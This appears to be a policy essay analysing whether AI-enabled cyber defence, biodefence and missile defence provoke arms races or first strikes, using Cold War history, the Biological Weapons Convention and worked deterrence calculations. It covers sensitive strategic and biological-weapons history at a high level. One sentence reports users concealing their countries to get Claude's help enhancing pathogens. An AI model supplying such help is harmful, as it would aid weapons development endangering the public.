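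The number of systems makes this worse. According to Lalwani, the American NC3 system has more than 150 separate parts, including satellites, radars and command posts on land and in the air. Suppose ten independent channels could each carry a launch order and an attacker had to block them all. With a 90% chance of blocking each channel, the attacker would have only a 35% chance of blocking all ten. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99% chance for each channel, and nobody could establish that figure without accessing the real network.

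Even blocking every communication channel might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. An attacker would also have to find and destroy the weapons before the target restored communications, so Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack might at best give the attacker time for other attacks.

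In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over NC3 "cannot be overstated". In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) warns more generally that a weapon kept completely secret may fail because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

The defence's owner cannot rehearse a full nuclear crisis either. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole American command-and-control system during a real crisis. The attacker may therefore doubt that its tools would work, while the owner doubts that its defences would stop them. If both plan cautiously, the attacker does not stake its survival on a cyberattack and the owner adds backup communications, neither of which requires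 more warheads.

### Where the comparison with missile defence fails

Unlike missile defences, cyber defences face real opponents every day. Lohn notes that states, companies and criminals are constantly launching and repelling cyberattacks. The owner of a defence can see which parts fail, and a rival can see which of its methods stop working. AI could also make deliberate tests more realistic, because testers may be able to use the same models as their adversaries, whereas missile testers cannot use an enemy's decoys.

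Still, ordinary attacks are a biased sample. A state that wants to keep its most valuable access for a war is unlikely to use it for routine spying, and most criminals have no interest in nuclear command networks. A defence might therefore stop thousands of attacks a day but fail against one that a rival had saved for a war.

Cyber defence can also protect the rival. When Glasswing leads to a repair in a widely used open-source program, users in every country can install it, including the governments of America's rivals. A missile interceptor in Alaska, by contrast, does not protect Russia or China. Where two states depend on the same software, better defence may make both safer, even if each loses access it had kept secret.

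That benefit depends on what happens between finding a flaw and fixing it, when the finder knows a possible way into everyone else's systems. Lohn points out that discovering flaws is essential to both attack and defence, so a rival cannot tell from a state's skill at finding them whether it reports them all or keeps some for its own use. A laboratory that scans the world's software can therefore look like a weapons programme, even if its intentions are good. Sharing defences adds another risk, because if many organisations relied on the same AI defender, an attacker who learned how to fool it could threaten them all.

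Protecting one's own NC3 mainly preserves one's own ability to retaliate, whereas a missile defence threatens the rival's. A state that trusts its command network has less reason to let junior officers launch weapons or to fire early in a crisis, which makes its rival safer. Gartzke and Lindsay expect deterrence to be most stable between states whose networks are strong enough to discourage intrusion. The rival may not welcome the improvement, because it loses a possible means of limiting damage in a war, but it has less to fear from an accidental launch.

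Using AI to protect NC3 could weaken this reassurance. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, but warned that even the perception that one was doing so could be destabilising. A rival might not be able to tell whether the AI was looking for intruders or helping to decide when to launch. The owner could say it kept the two functions separate, but proving this would require a way for the rival to inspect the software without learning its weaknesses.

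### Has any rival built up in response?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state expanding its cyber arsenal because a rival's cyber defence improved. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that this does not happen than it would be for missiles, because satellites cannot count secret ways into a network and governments rarely publish their reasons for acquiring them. Even the planning papers that showed how Washington and Moscow responded to each other's missile defences took decades to become public.

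Some Chinese activity that looks like a response to better American defences may have other causes. Withers reports an American intelligence assessment that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States so that they could disrupt it during a major crisis. A state might want such access whether or not American defences were improving. China also reportedly has dozens of programmes to automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seems to have inspired them, which suggests that China started them more to imitate a promising technology than out of fear of American defences.

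The best-documented response to a secret capability is the Soviet Union's response to American submarine tracking. After a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed how well the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, the Soviet Union gave them longer-range missiles and kept them closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. Long attributes the change largely to the spies. Holmes gives more weight to the new missiles, whose longer range let Soviet commanders follow an old preference for operating near their own coast. On either account, the Soviet Union made its submarines harder to reach, which protected its ability to retaliate better than adding submarines in the same exposed waters would have.

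## Could AI-enabled biodefence be mistaken for preparation to attack?

Laboratories that develop protection against dangerous diseases need some of the same skills and equipment as laboratories that make biological weapons. A rival therefore has to guess what another country's biodefence is for, as well as how well it works.

### What AI-enabled biodefence covers

Biodefence is everything a country does to limit the harm from a disease that someone spreads on purpose. Hospitals and sewage laboratories look for early signs of an unfamiliar infection, and AI can help distinguish these from ordinary illness. Researchers use AI to propose vaccines and drugs. Governments stockpile medicines and masks. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air even when nobody knows which germ is in it.

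Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, sort biodefence measures into those that delay an attack, detect it, combat it or help people withstand it. They warn that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, because the physical infrastructure for defence is slow to build.

Much of this work is at an early stage. In June 2026, *Cambridge Researchers Use AI To Develop Vaccine To Fight Virus Strains* (Funk, 2026) described a vaccine meant to work against strains that do not exist yet, which one of the professors involved called "future proof". American homeland security officials said in September that new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

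Developers can test whether a vaccine is safe and produces an immune response, but they cannot measure how well it protects people against a disease that nobody has caught. Natural outbreaks test other parts of the system. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of disease monitoring. But an attacker could choose a disease that the monitoring system would miss.

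In an invented example, each infected person would infect three others if a country did nothing. Cleaner air prevents 40% of these infections, and isolating the sick prevents 30% of the rest, so each case leads to 1.26 more. If a new vaccine prevents half of those, the figure falls to 0.63, and 1,000 cases shrink to about 10 after ten rounds of infection. If the vaccine prevents only a tenth, the figure is 1.13, and the 1,000 cases grow to about 3,500. A cautious rival would assume that the country could stop the outbreak, even though the country itself, if cautious, would assume that it could not.

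### What a rival might fear

A rival might fear that a well-protected country could start a biological war without suffering from it. The US Army, for example, wants to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026). An American reader would probably take this to mean surviving someone else's attack, but a Russian or Chinese planner might wonder whether the United States might start the war itself.

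Doubt about the defence should make such an attack less likely. A government that did not know whether its vaccine would prevent half of infections or a tenth would be reckless to release a contagious disease. But an attacker would know which disease it planned to use and could prepare for that one in secret, so a defence that was unreliable against surprises might still protect it.

Even good protection at home would leave other countries exposed. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that vaccination protected almost all Soviet citizens against one contagious disease that their government had turned into a weapon. Far fewer people were vaccinated in several countries near China, so the disease could easily have spread to those countries if the Soviet Union had used the weapon against China.

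A rival might also suspect that defensive laboratories were hiding a weapons programme. Writing for Rorotoko, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz points out that offensive, defensive and civilian work overlap, and that offensive programmes leave few signs that are easy to detect. Better defences would not reduce this suspicion and might strengthen it, because scientists who are good at stopping diseases may also be good at making them worse.

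AI makes this harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see what a government asks its models to do. Researchers who want a lasting vaccine have to predict how a virus might change, and an attacker would want the same predictions. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Those users may have had no government ties, but a government could hide its requests too, especially if it ran its own model.

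### A treaty that permits defensive research

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries may still keep germs and toxins for defence, because the ban covers only types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty does not define what quantities are justified, and it does not provide for inspectors. Britain's original draft had included verification and a ban on research for weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

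The United States had made a similar distinction. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, his government still allowed research into their offensive aspects where defence required it. Malet (2012) argues that countries caught in a security dilemma, in which each one's precautions alarm the others, intensified their research under the convention's allowance for defence just as genetic engineering was becoming available.

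### What Moscow believed after 1969

The Soviet Union signed the convention while building the largest biological weapons programme in the world. It justified the programme partly by its belief that the Americans were cheating.

The United States had destroyed its weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg later interviewed scientists from the Soviet programme. All of them had been required to attend KGB briefings on the supposed American weapons work, and some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme had ended, but may not have told the planners who relied on them.

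The usual story was that the United States had moved the work to universities and private companies. A Soviet official could not have disproved this by visiting the old weapons laboratories, even if they were completely empty.

American intelligence had encouraged the belief. From about 1965 it fed Moscow false information about American biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, the false reports included a claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Officials stopped the operation in mid-1971, after someone at a briefing alerted the National Security Council. Unlike the later plan to fake missile defence tests, this deception did send Moscow false information.

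Raymond Garthoff asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that false stories of this kind may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on one weapon, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But none of the available Politburo documents mentions the American reports, and none of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of them. The deception may have increased production of that weapon, but there is little evidence that it caused the Soviet programme as a whole.

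The programme had many other causes. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, so it already had institutes and officers who wanted the work to continue. Its generals tended to copy new Western technology, worried about the military balance with the United States and China, and expected to keep the programme secret. The country's civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.

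Soviet biologists also wanted money. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet genetics was falling far behind the West and thought the military would pay for it. He supposedly said that nobody would support an offer of ten drugs, but an offer of one weapon would get full support. Claims about secret American research helped people like Ovchinnikov argue for funding, much as SDI later helped the Soviet defence industry.

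Soviet scientists tried to make diseases that resisted existing medicines and escaped standard medical tests, according to the Bangor Daily News. Like the penetration aids on a missile, these features were meant to get past defences. They show that a country determined to attack may design its weapons around a known defence, but they do not show that better American medicine provoked the programme.

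The government hid the programme from most of its own officials. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers knew of the concealment. They also show that Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Politburo, described the programme to Gorbachev in a memo of 15 May 1990. Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same. That claim was about two decades old by then and still helped those who wanted the programme to continue.

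### The American projects revealed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed that the United States had been secretly imitating the steps an enemy would take to build a biological arsenal. There were three projects:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified germ that Russian scientists had made, to see whether the American vaccine would stop it.
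- The CIA had a contractor build and test a model of a Soviet biological bomb.
- The Pentagon built a small production plant, to find out how easily others could do so and whether such a plant would give itself away. It made only harmless substitutes.

The agencies wanted to learn about threats they could not otherwise examine. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the Americans had asked Russia for its modified germ and not received it, and that the CIA had tried to buy the bomb. A realistic test of biodefence needs the enemy's weapon, just as a realistic test of missile defence needs the enemy's decoys. But a country that makes such a weapon to test its defences looks as though it is arming.

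The White House said the research was purely defensive and complied with the convention. Alexander Gorbovsky, a Russian munitions official, replied that countries could develop vaccines but that developing a new strain would break the ban, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). The Pentagon said it had not yet made the strain and was waiting for further reviews.

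Lawyers disagreed most about the bomb. Jonathan Tucker (2004) explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that whether the convention allows germs and toxins depends on their purpose, but that critics read its ban on weapons and delivery equipment as unconditional. Otherwise, they argued, a country could collect every component of a biological weapon and call the work defensive. Intelligence officials said their model bomb had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

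The vaccine test was easier to defend legally, because the convention allows work on germs for protection. The bomb's legality was more doubtful, because the convention makes no explicit exception for building weapons to study them. However, the convention bans equipment "designed" for hostile use, and the government could argue that a model without a fuse was not designed for that. The convention has no court to decide between these readings.

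The secrecy probably did more damage than the experiments. Members of the convention have exchanged annual declarations since 1986 to build confidence, and the United States had presented its own as a model for others, but it had left out all three projects. Jonathan Tucker writes that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. He also says that some National Security Council staff did not know about all the secret work and that Congress had not been told of the change in policy. The Pentagon insisted that it had given Congress the appropriate briefings.

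Foreign governments said little in public at first. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off suspicious work as biodefence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the report, and the American civilian biodefence budget then rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Jonathan Tucker warned that this growth, together with secret experiments, could create a "biological security dilemma" and start an arms race.

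There appears to be no publicly documented case of a country starting a biological weapons programme in response. But people who wanted such weapons could still cite the American example. When Vladimir Putin wrote in 2012 that future weapons would use "genetic" technology, some Russian commentators supported the idea by arguing that the United States was already developing such weapons, according to Zilinskas. This shows how the argument can spread, but not that it decided Russian policy.

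### Why the treaty still has no inspectors

In the summer of 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would miss some cheats and would endanger American biodefence and industry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Most other countries disagreed. Jonathan Tucker says the United States rejected the agreement partly because it feared exposing classified biodefence research. The Pentagon denied that it was protecting the secret projects but complained that the agreement would make biodefence very hard.

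The Soviet record suggests that the prospect of inspection can affect even a well-hidden programme. In 1986 the Politburo began setting dates for destroying its biological weapons, partly because it expected foreign visits under a planned treaty on chemical weapons. But research continued, and the military repeatedly delayed the destruction.

Countries are again discussing how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A working group is preparing recommendations on seven topics, including compliance and verification, for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made progress at its August session on a body to review scientific developments, but had only five days left to finish negotiating. Countries remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. On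 7 December, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the group that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Why public health defences may provoke less

Unlike missile defence, biodefence does not threaten a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that obeys the Biological Weapons Convention has no biological deterrent to lose. Only a country with a secret arsenal would need new weapons to get past a better vaccine, and it could not openly explain why it needed them.

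Much of biodefence is also useful when nobody attacks. Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law and the problem of intent*, distinguishes preparations such as equipping hospitals and monitoring disease, which bring direct practical benefits, from "threat assessment", which explores how germs might become weapons and is less credibly defensive. The distinction suggests which designs should worry a rival least:

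| Design | Use against natural disease | What a rival could check | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in public buildings | High | The equipment and how well it cleans air | Some protection for its own people |
| Disease monitoring with shared results | High | Reports, against its own data | Earlier warning if the disease spread back |
| Vaccine factories that supply other countries | High | Capacity and deliveries | It could vaccinate its own people first |
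| A secret stockpile against one rare disease | Low | Almost nothing | Protection if it planned to use that disease |
| Secret work on new germs to test defences | Uncertain | Almost nothing | Knowledge it could use in weapons |

Cleaning the air comes closest to a biodefence that both sides can verify. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes, and the result should mostly hold for an unfamiliar airborne germ. Publishing these measurements would not help an attacker much. But even an open programme might have to hide which diseases its detectors miss, just as cyber defenders might have to hide weaknesses in their systems.

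Sharing could also reduce the fear that only one side would be safe. A country could publish an AI-designed vaccine and let foreign laboratories test it, or help other countries make it. Its rival would then gain the same protection. A promise to share doses later would be less convincing, because in an outbreak every government would want to supply its own population first.

Jonathan Tucker recommends declaring every biodefence project, including classified ones, but leaving out dangerous technical details. Projects that use AI could follow the same principle by declaring which models they use for biological design and why. Tucker also proposes joint research with allies and Russia, so that foreign scientists can see what the work is for. But cooperation requires access on both sides, and Russia refused to share a germ it had modified and kept its military laboratories closed to Western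 scientists.

A policy of deterrence by resilience gives a government a reason to be open about its defences, because a defence can only discourage attackers who know about it. That openness could also alarm a rival that expected to remain unprotected. Offering the rival the same filters and vaccine designs would address this fear, though it would not prove that the government had no secret laboratory.

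## Does doubt about a defence make a first strike more likely or less?

Doubt about a missile defence can affect whether either state would want to strike first, as well as how many weapons they build. A state that has lost most of its arsenal to a first strike could fire back only a few warheads, and even a weak defence might stop them.

In another invented example, the rival has 300 warheads, 60 of which would survive an attack by the owner. The owner can take 40 shots, each at a different warhead, and would find 50 arriving warheads unacceptable.

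| Intercept probability | Warheads that arrive if the rival strikes first | Warheads that arrive if the rival waits and retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 296 | 56 |
| 25% | 290 | 50 |
| 80% | 268 | 28 |

The owner, planning on 10%, expects 56 warheads to arrive even after its best attack, which is enough to deter it. The rival, planning on 80%, fears that only 28 would arrive and that the owner might accept that much damage. In a crisis, the rival's leaders might think they had to fire while they could still do serious damage, even though the owner did not intend to attack.

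Firing first would raise the number of warheads that reach the owner from 28 to 268, but it would not save the rival, because the owner's submarines and other surviving forces would still retaliate. A first strike could appeal only to leaders who were convinced that war was coming anyway, or who thought they could destroy enough of the owner's weapons to survive the response. The example leaves out bombers and cruise missiles, which these interceptors could not stop. It also treats the number of surviving warheads as known, when it may be as uncertain as the intercept probability. If 90 warheads survived instead of 60, 58 would arrive even with an intercept probability of 80%.

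### RAND's stability index

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, tried to measure how much each superpower could gain by striking first. He describes the method in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Analysts of deterrence usually compared the consequences of starting a nuclear war with those of staying at peace. Kent thought leaders in a deep crisis might instead compare the consequences of striking first with those of waiting and suffering the enemy's first strike, an idea he took from Schelling.

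Kent defined a state's cost in a nuclear war as the share of its own "value" that it loses, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that it fails to destroy. Value covers people, war industry, military forces and leadership. If each side loses 70% of its value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. It equals one if neither side gains anything by going first, and zero if either side's cost of going first is zero.

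The weight of 0.3 was Kent's judgement of how much leaders care about hurting the enemy, and other weights would change the results. The index covers only the forces on each side. Kent left out stress, bad information and mistaken beliefs about the enemy's intentions because he did not think anyone could quantify them. He used the index to compare forces, not to estimate how likely war was.

In the 300-warhead example, suppose that 100 arriving warheads would destroy everything the owner values, that fewer would do proportionately less damage, and that the owner would destroy the rival completely whoever struck first. At an intercept probability of 80%, the owner loses 28% of what it values if it strikes first and all of it if it waits, so its ratio is 0.28. The rival loses everything either way, but if it waits, 72% of what the owner values survives. That raises the rival's cost from 1 to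 about 1.22, so its ratio is 0.82.

| Intercept probability used in planning | Owner's ratio | Rival's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Both use 10% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Both use 80% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Owner uses 10%, rival uses 80% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

If both sides trust the defence, Kent's index falls by more than half. The index barely changes if the owner distrusts the defence, even when the rival fears the worst, because the owner has much more to gain than the rival does from striking first. On these assumptions, doubt makes war less likely than confidence would. But the rival cannot see the owner's estimate, and may suppose that the owner also believes the defence is 80% effective and is fully tempted to strike first. Kent's index does not account for what one side thinks the other believes.

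### Defences that protect only the side that strikes first

Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk described a defence by its "defense potential", the number of missile warheads it could stop in an attack. In one of their hypothetical cases, each superpower could stop 3,800. The United States had 2,000 warheads in 1,000 silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union had 7,000 missile warheads, 5,000 of them accurate enough to destroy silos.

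If the Soviet Union fired those 5,000 warheads first, 1,200 would get through. With five aimed at each silo, every warhead would have a 24% chance of arriving and then a 70% chance of destroying its target, so about 400 silos would survive, holding 800 warheads. Counting those on its submarines, the United States could retaliate with 3,800 warheads, exactly as many as the Soviet defence could stop. If the United States struck first, the Soviet defence would stop all 1,500 of its silo-killing warheads. The Soviet Union could then fire back all 7,000 of its own warheads, and 3,200 would get through.

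The Soviet Union could escape missile attack only by striking first, which Kent called "conditional survival". This applied only to missiles, since American bombers could still retaliate. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that the United States could reach full protection against missiles without either side being greatly tempted to strike along the way, provided an enemy could not easily destroy the defences.

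Kent calculated the index for different levels of defence and found a region of low stability in the middle, which he called a "sinkhole". Stability was fairly high if neither side had defences, or if one or both had very strong ones. If only one side had a strong defence, it would suffer little and the other would suffer terribly, whoever struck first. The index was lowest when the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000, because each could then greatly reduce the damage to itself by striking first. Kent recalls that a senior SDI official said "This is where we want to be" while pointing near the middle of this chart.

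In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler concluded that nationwide missile defences generally weakened first-strike stability when they competed with the other superpower's offensive forces. They thought there might be a level of defence high enough to stop accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries, but too low to weaken stability. The first planned phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative seemed to exceed that level.

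These calculations treat each defence's capability as known. If a defence might stop anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000 warheads, neither government could tell whether it was in the sinkhole. Kent and Thaler's safe level is also hard to apply to an untested defence, because a rival would judge the defence by the most warheads it might stop.

### Why an attacker might hesitate

Supporters of SDI argued that doubt would prevent a war. In *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Kim Holmes (1987) reasoned that military planners assume the worst about an opponent, so Soviet planners would probably credit American defences with more than they could do. Holmes wrote that if America had no defences, Moscow could calculate almost exactly how many warheads it needed to destroy American missiles and command centres. If America had defences, a Soviet strike might destroy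 the missile silos but miss the command centres, or destroy both and miss the bomber bases. A disarming strike depends on hitting all of these targets at the right time.

Holmes cites an estimate by the Marshall Institute, a Washington research organisation, that the Soviet Union would need 38,000 warheads to destroy 1,000 important American military sites behind a defence that was 90% effective. If the defence engages every warhead, 38 per site gives a 98% chance that at least one gets through to each site. For at least the same chance, an attacker would need two warheads per site if the defence stopped 10% of them and 18 if it stopped 80%. An attacker that knew only that the defence would stop between 10% and 80% would need between 2,000 and 18,000 warheads, and a cautious one would not attack with fewer than 18,000.

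This kind of doubt complicates small attacks even more. Peters worries that an adversary might launch a carefully limited attack on a largely undefended United States, believing that the US would not dare to respond. If a defence might stop 80% of the warheads aimed at a single base, the attacker would have to send 18 to be confident of hitting the base, and an attack of that size might no longer look limited. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) rejects the idea that missile defences are destabilising, calling it a dated Cold War notion.

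Holmes's argument is sound but incomplete, because the caution he describes applies to retaliation too. A Soviet planner who overestimated American defences would have been less confident both of winning a war by attacking and of deterring an American attack. Holmes could ignore the second effect because he believed that Moscow did not fear an American first strike, but the Soviet leaders' reaction to SDI suggests that they did fear one.

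In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment accepted that uncertainty about a defence might make an aggressor less willing to take risks in a crisis, but pointed out that both sides would try to reduce the uncertainty by deploying more weapons and countermeasures. If so, the two countries might be more cautious in a crisis but also end up in an arms race.

### When doubt restrains and when it frightens

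Doubt about a defence restrains a state that hopes to gain by attacking, but alarms one that expects to be attacked. A government can have both motives, as the Soviet Union may have had, and its rival may not know which is stronger. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that an American lead in defences could be stabilising if Moscow was sure that the United States would never strike first. Without that confidence, the Soviet Union might attack early, perhaps partly to use up American interceptors.

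The size of the defence also matters. With 40 shots and an intercept probability between 10% and 80%, it would stop between four and 32 warheads on average. If fewer than 54 of the rival's warheads survive an attack, the owner can expect fewer than 50 to arrive even if the probability is only 10%. If 82 or more survive, it can expect at least 50 to arrive even if the probability is 80%. Doubt about the probability therefore affects whether the owner should expect 50 to arrive only when between 54 and 81 survive. A state with 600 surviving warheads could ignore this defence, though it might still worry about a future one with far more interceptors.

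What the defence protects can matter more than how well it works. If the owner's 40 shots could defend only its missile silos, all 60 of the rival's surviving warheads could reach cities, and the rival would keep its deterrent. The rival would also find it harder to disarm the owner by surprise. *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* (Anna, 1985), another Heritage paper from the SDI years, proposed deploying this kind of defence first because it would make a Soviet attack on American missiles less promising. The Nixon administration had already approved a similar defence in 1969, primarily to protect retaliatory forces, according to *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*.

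A defence that covered only cities would give each government a reason to fire first, because it would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate while leaving the owner's own missiles exposed. Doubt about whether such a defence would work could restrain the owner, but it would do little to reassure the rival.

The Office of Technology Assessment was most concerned about a defence that could protect either silos or cities but not both, because a state might strike first and then use the whole defence against a "ragged", poorly coordinated retaliation. AI could make this problem worse by letting commanders reassign interceptors within seconds. A rival might count the interceptors correctly and still not know what they would defend. Because Golden Dome's stated aim is to protect the whole country, a rival has little reason to assume that its interceptors would defend only silos.

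A defence in orbit might itself be the first target. If each side's satellites could destroy the other's, the side that struck first might leave its opponent undefended and keep its own defence. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this arrangement extremely unstable. Each side would have a reason to use its satellites before losing them, much as an intruder might use access to a computer network before the defender closes it. Doubt about how well the satellites stop missiles would not remove this danger, because hitting a satellite on a predictable orbit is a different and often easier task.

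### Launching on warning, dispersing and delegating

Instead of attacking, a frightened rival can make sure that more of its weapons would survive a strike or that someone could fire them in time. This is usually safer than starting a nuclear war, but some of these measures increase the risk of an accident.

The quickest is launching on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. In the 300-warhead example, a rival that launched everything in time could send all 300 warheads at the owner without building any more missiles, and 268 would arrive even at an intercept probability of 80%. Even the possibility of such a launch helps deter an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that neither superpower could be sure the other's missiles would still be in their silos when its own arrived.

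Launching on warning gives leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In 1979, live American warning screens displayed a training scenario that looked like a large Soviet attack. If a serious false alarm occurred once every five years and leaders wrongly launched in one case out of a hundred, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be nearly 10%. A state might accept this risk if it believed it would otherwise lose its deterrent, and doubt about a rival's defence could lead it to believe this even if the defence did not work at all.

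Automating the defence adds another risk. Hitting a missile from orbit during its boost phase leaves no time for a long discussion, so computers would have to make much of the decision. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a malfunction could set off a chain of reactions between the two sides' forces. For instance, a system that mistook a space launch for an attack might fire interceptors, and the other country might take this for the start of an attack on its satellites. The same study also gave an argument for automation, which is that it forces planners to decide calmly and in advance how to respond.

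Dispersal means sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons and preparing bombers to take off quickly. Kent argued that this makes war less likely, though most people assume the opposite. Forces that are harder to destroy make waiting less risky and give the enemy less reason to attack. In the example, the rival would need 82 surviving warheads to be sure of landing 50 against an 80% defence. It could reach 82 by protecting 22 more of the warheads it already had. At its existing survival rate of one in five, it would have to build 110 new ones instead.

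Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, likewise found that the types of weapon and their readiness mattered more than the total number. Kent still preferred forces that were safe every day to forces that leaders had to disperse in a crisis. An opponent who saw submarines leave port and missile trucks leave their bases might think they were preparing to attack, and Kent's index leaves out such misunderstandings. Mobile weapons can also have accidents, which become more likely as more people and vehicles are involved.

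A government might delegate launch authority in case an attack kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that governments afraid of advanced AI might pass this authority down the chain of command, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. They warn that such steps would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

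Neither step would get more warheads past a missile defence, so a government that mainly feared interceptors would gain less from these steps than from dispersal. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which would make missile defences irrelevant. That threat may not be credible, because studies attribute the cooling in a nuclear winter mainly to soot from burning cities.

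### Attacking before the AI is ready

A rival that expects AI to give the owner a working defence might also consider a preventive attack while the defence is being developed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, starting with cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat of sabotage could deter dangerous projects.

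Goldstein and Salib describe the opposite temptation. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might attack its rivals before they could build their own. They think nuclear weapons may prevent this. Warheads rely on old and simple technology, submarines are well hidden, and the weapons are not connected to a network that an AI could hack directly. They are not certain this protection would last, and they regard that question as the most important one in the AI race.

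Doubt should discourage an open attack on a nuclear-armed country's AI laboratories. The attacker would run an immediate risk of nuclear retaliation to prevent a defence that might never work. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is less dangerous to the attacker, so doubt would discourage it less. A government might think it worthwhile to damage a rival's computers even if they had only a small chance of ever designing an effective defence.

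A country ahead in AI would also struggle to prove that it was not working on such a defence. The same models could help to design interceptors, civilian satellites or medicines, and foreign observers could see the data centres without knowing what the country was using them for. Its assurances would be hard to verify, as are promises about the purpose of biodefence laboratories.

### Windows of vulnerability

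The danger depends partly on how fast a rival's technology improves. If it improves faster than a state can adapt, the state's deterrent is exposed for a time, which is called a window of vulnerability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy gave the example of the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines. He did not rule out further windows, but thought that states would usually have time for countermeasures. Lalwani added that a very sudden leap in AI could change that judgement.

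Software could create a temporary opportunity for a first strike faster than new hardware could. In the 300-warhead example, an intercept probability of 20% lets 52 retaliating warheads through. If an update raised it to 40% overnight, only 44 would arrive. The rival would need six more survivors to restore its deterrent, which means building 30 more warheads if only one in five survives. Building them could take years, while dispersing a few more missiles might take days, so a sudden advance in AI would probably affect alert levels before the size of arsenals.

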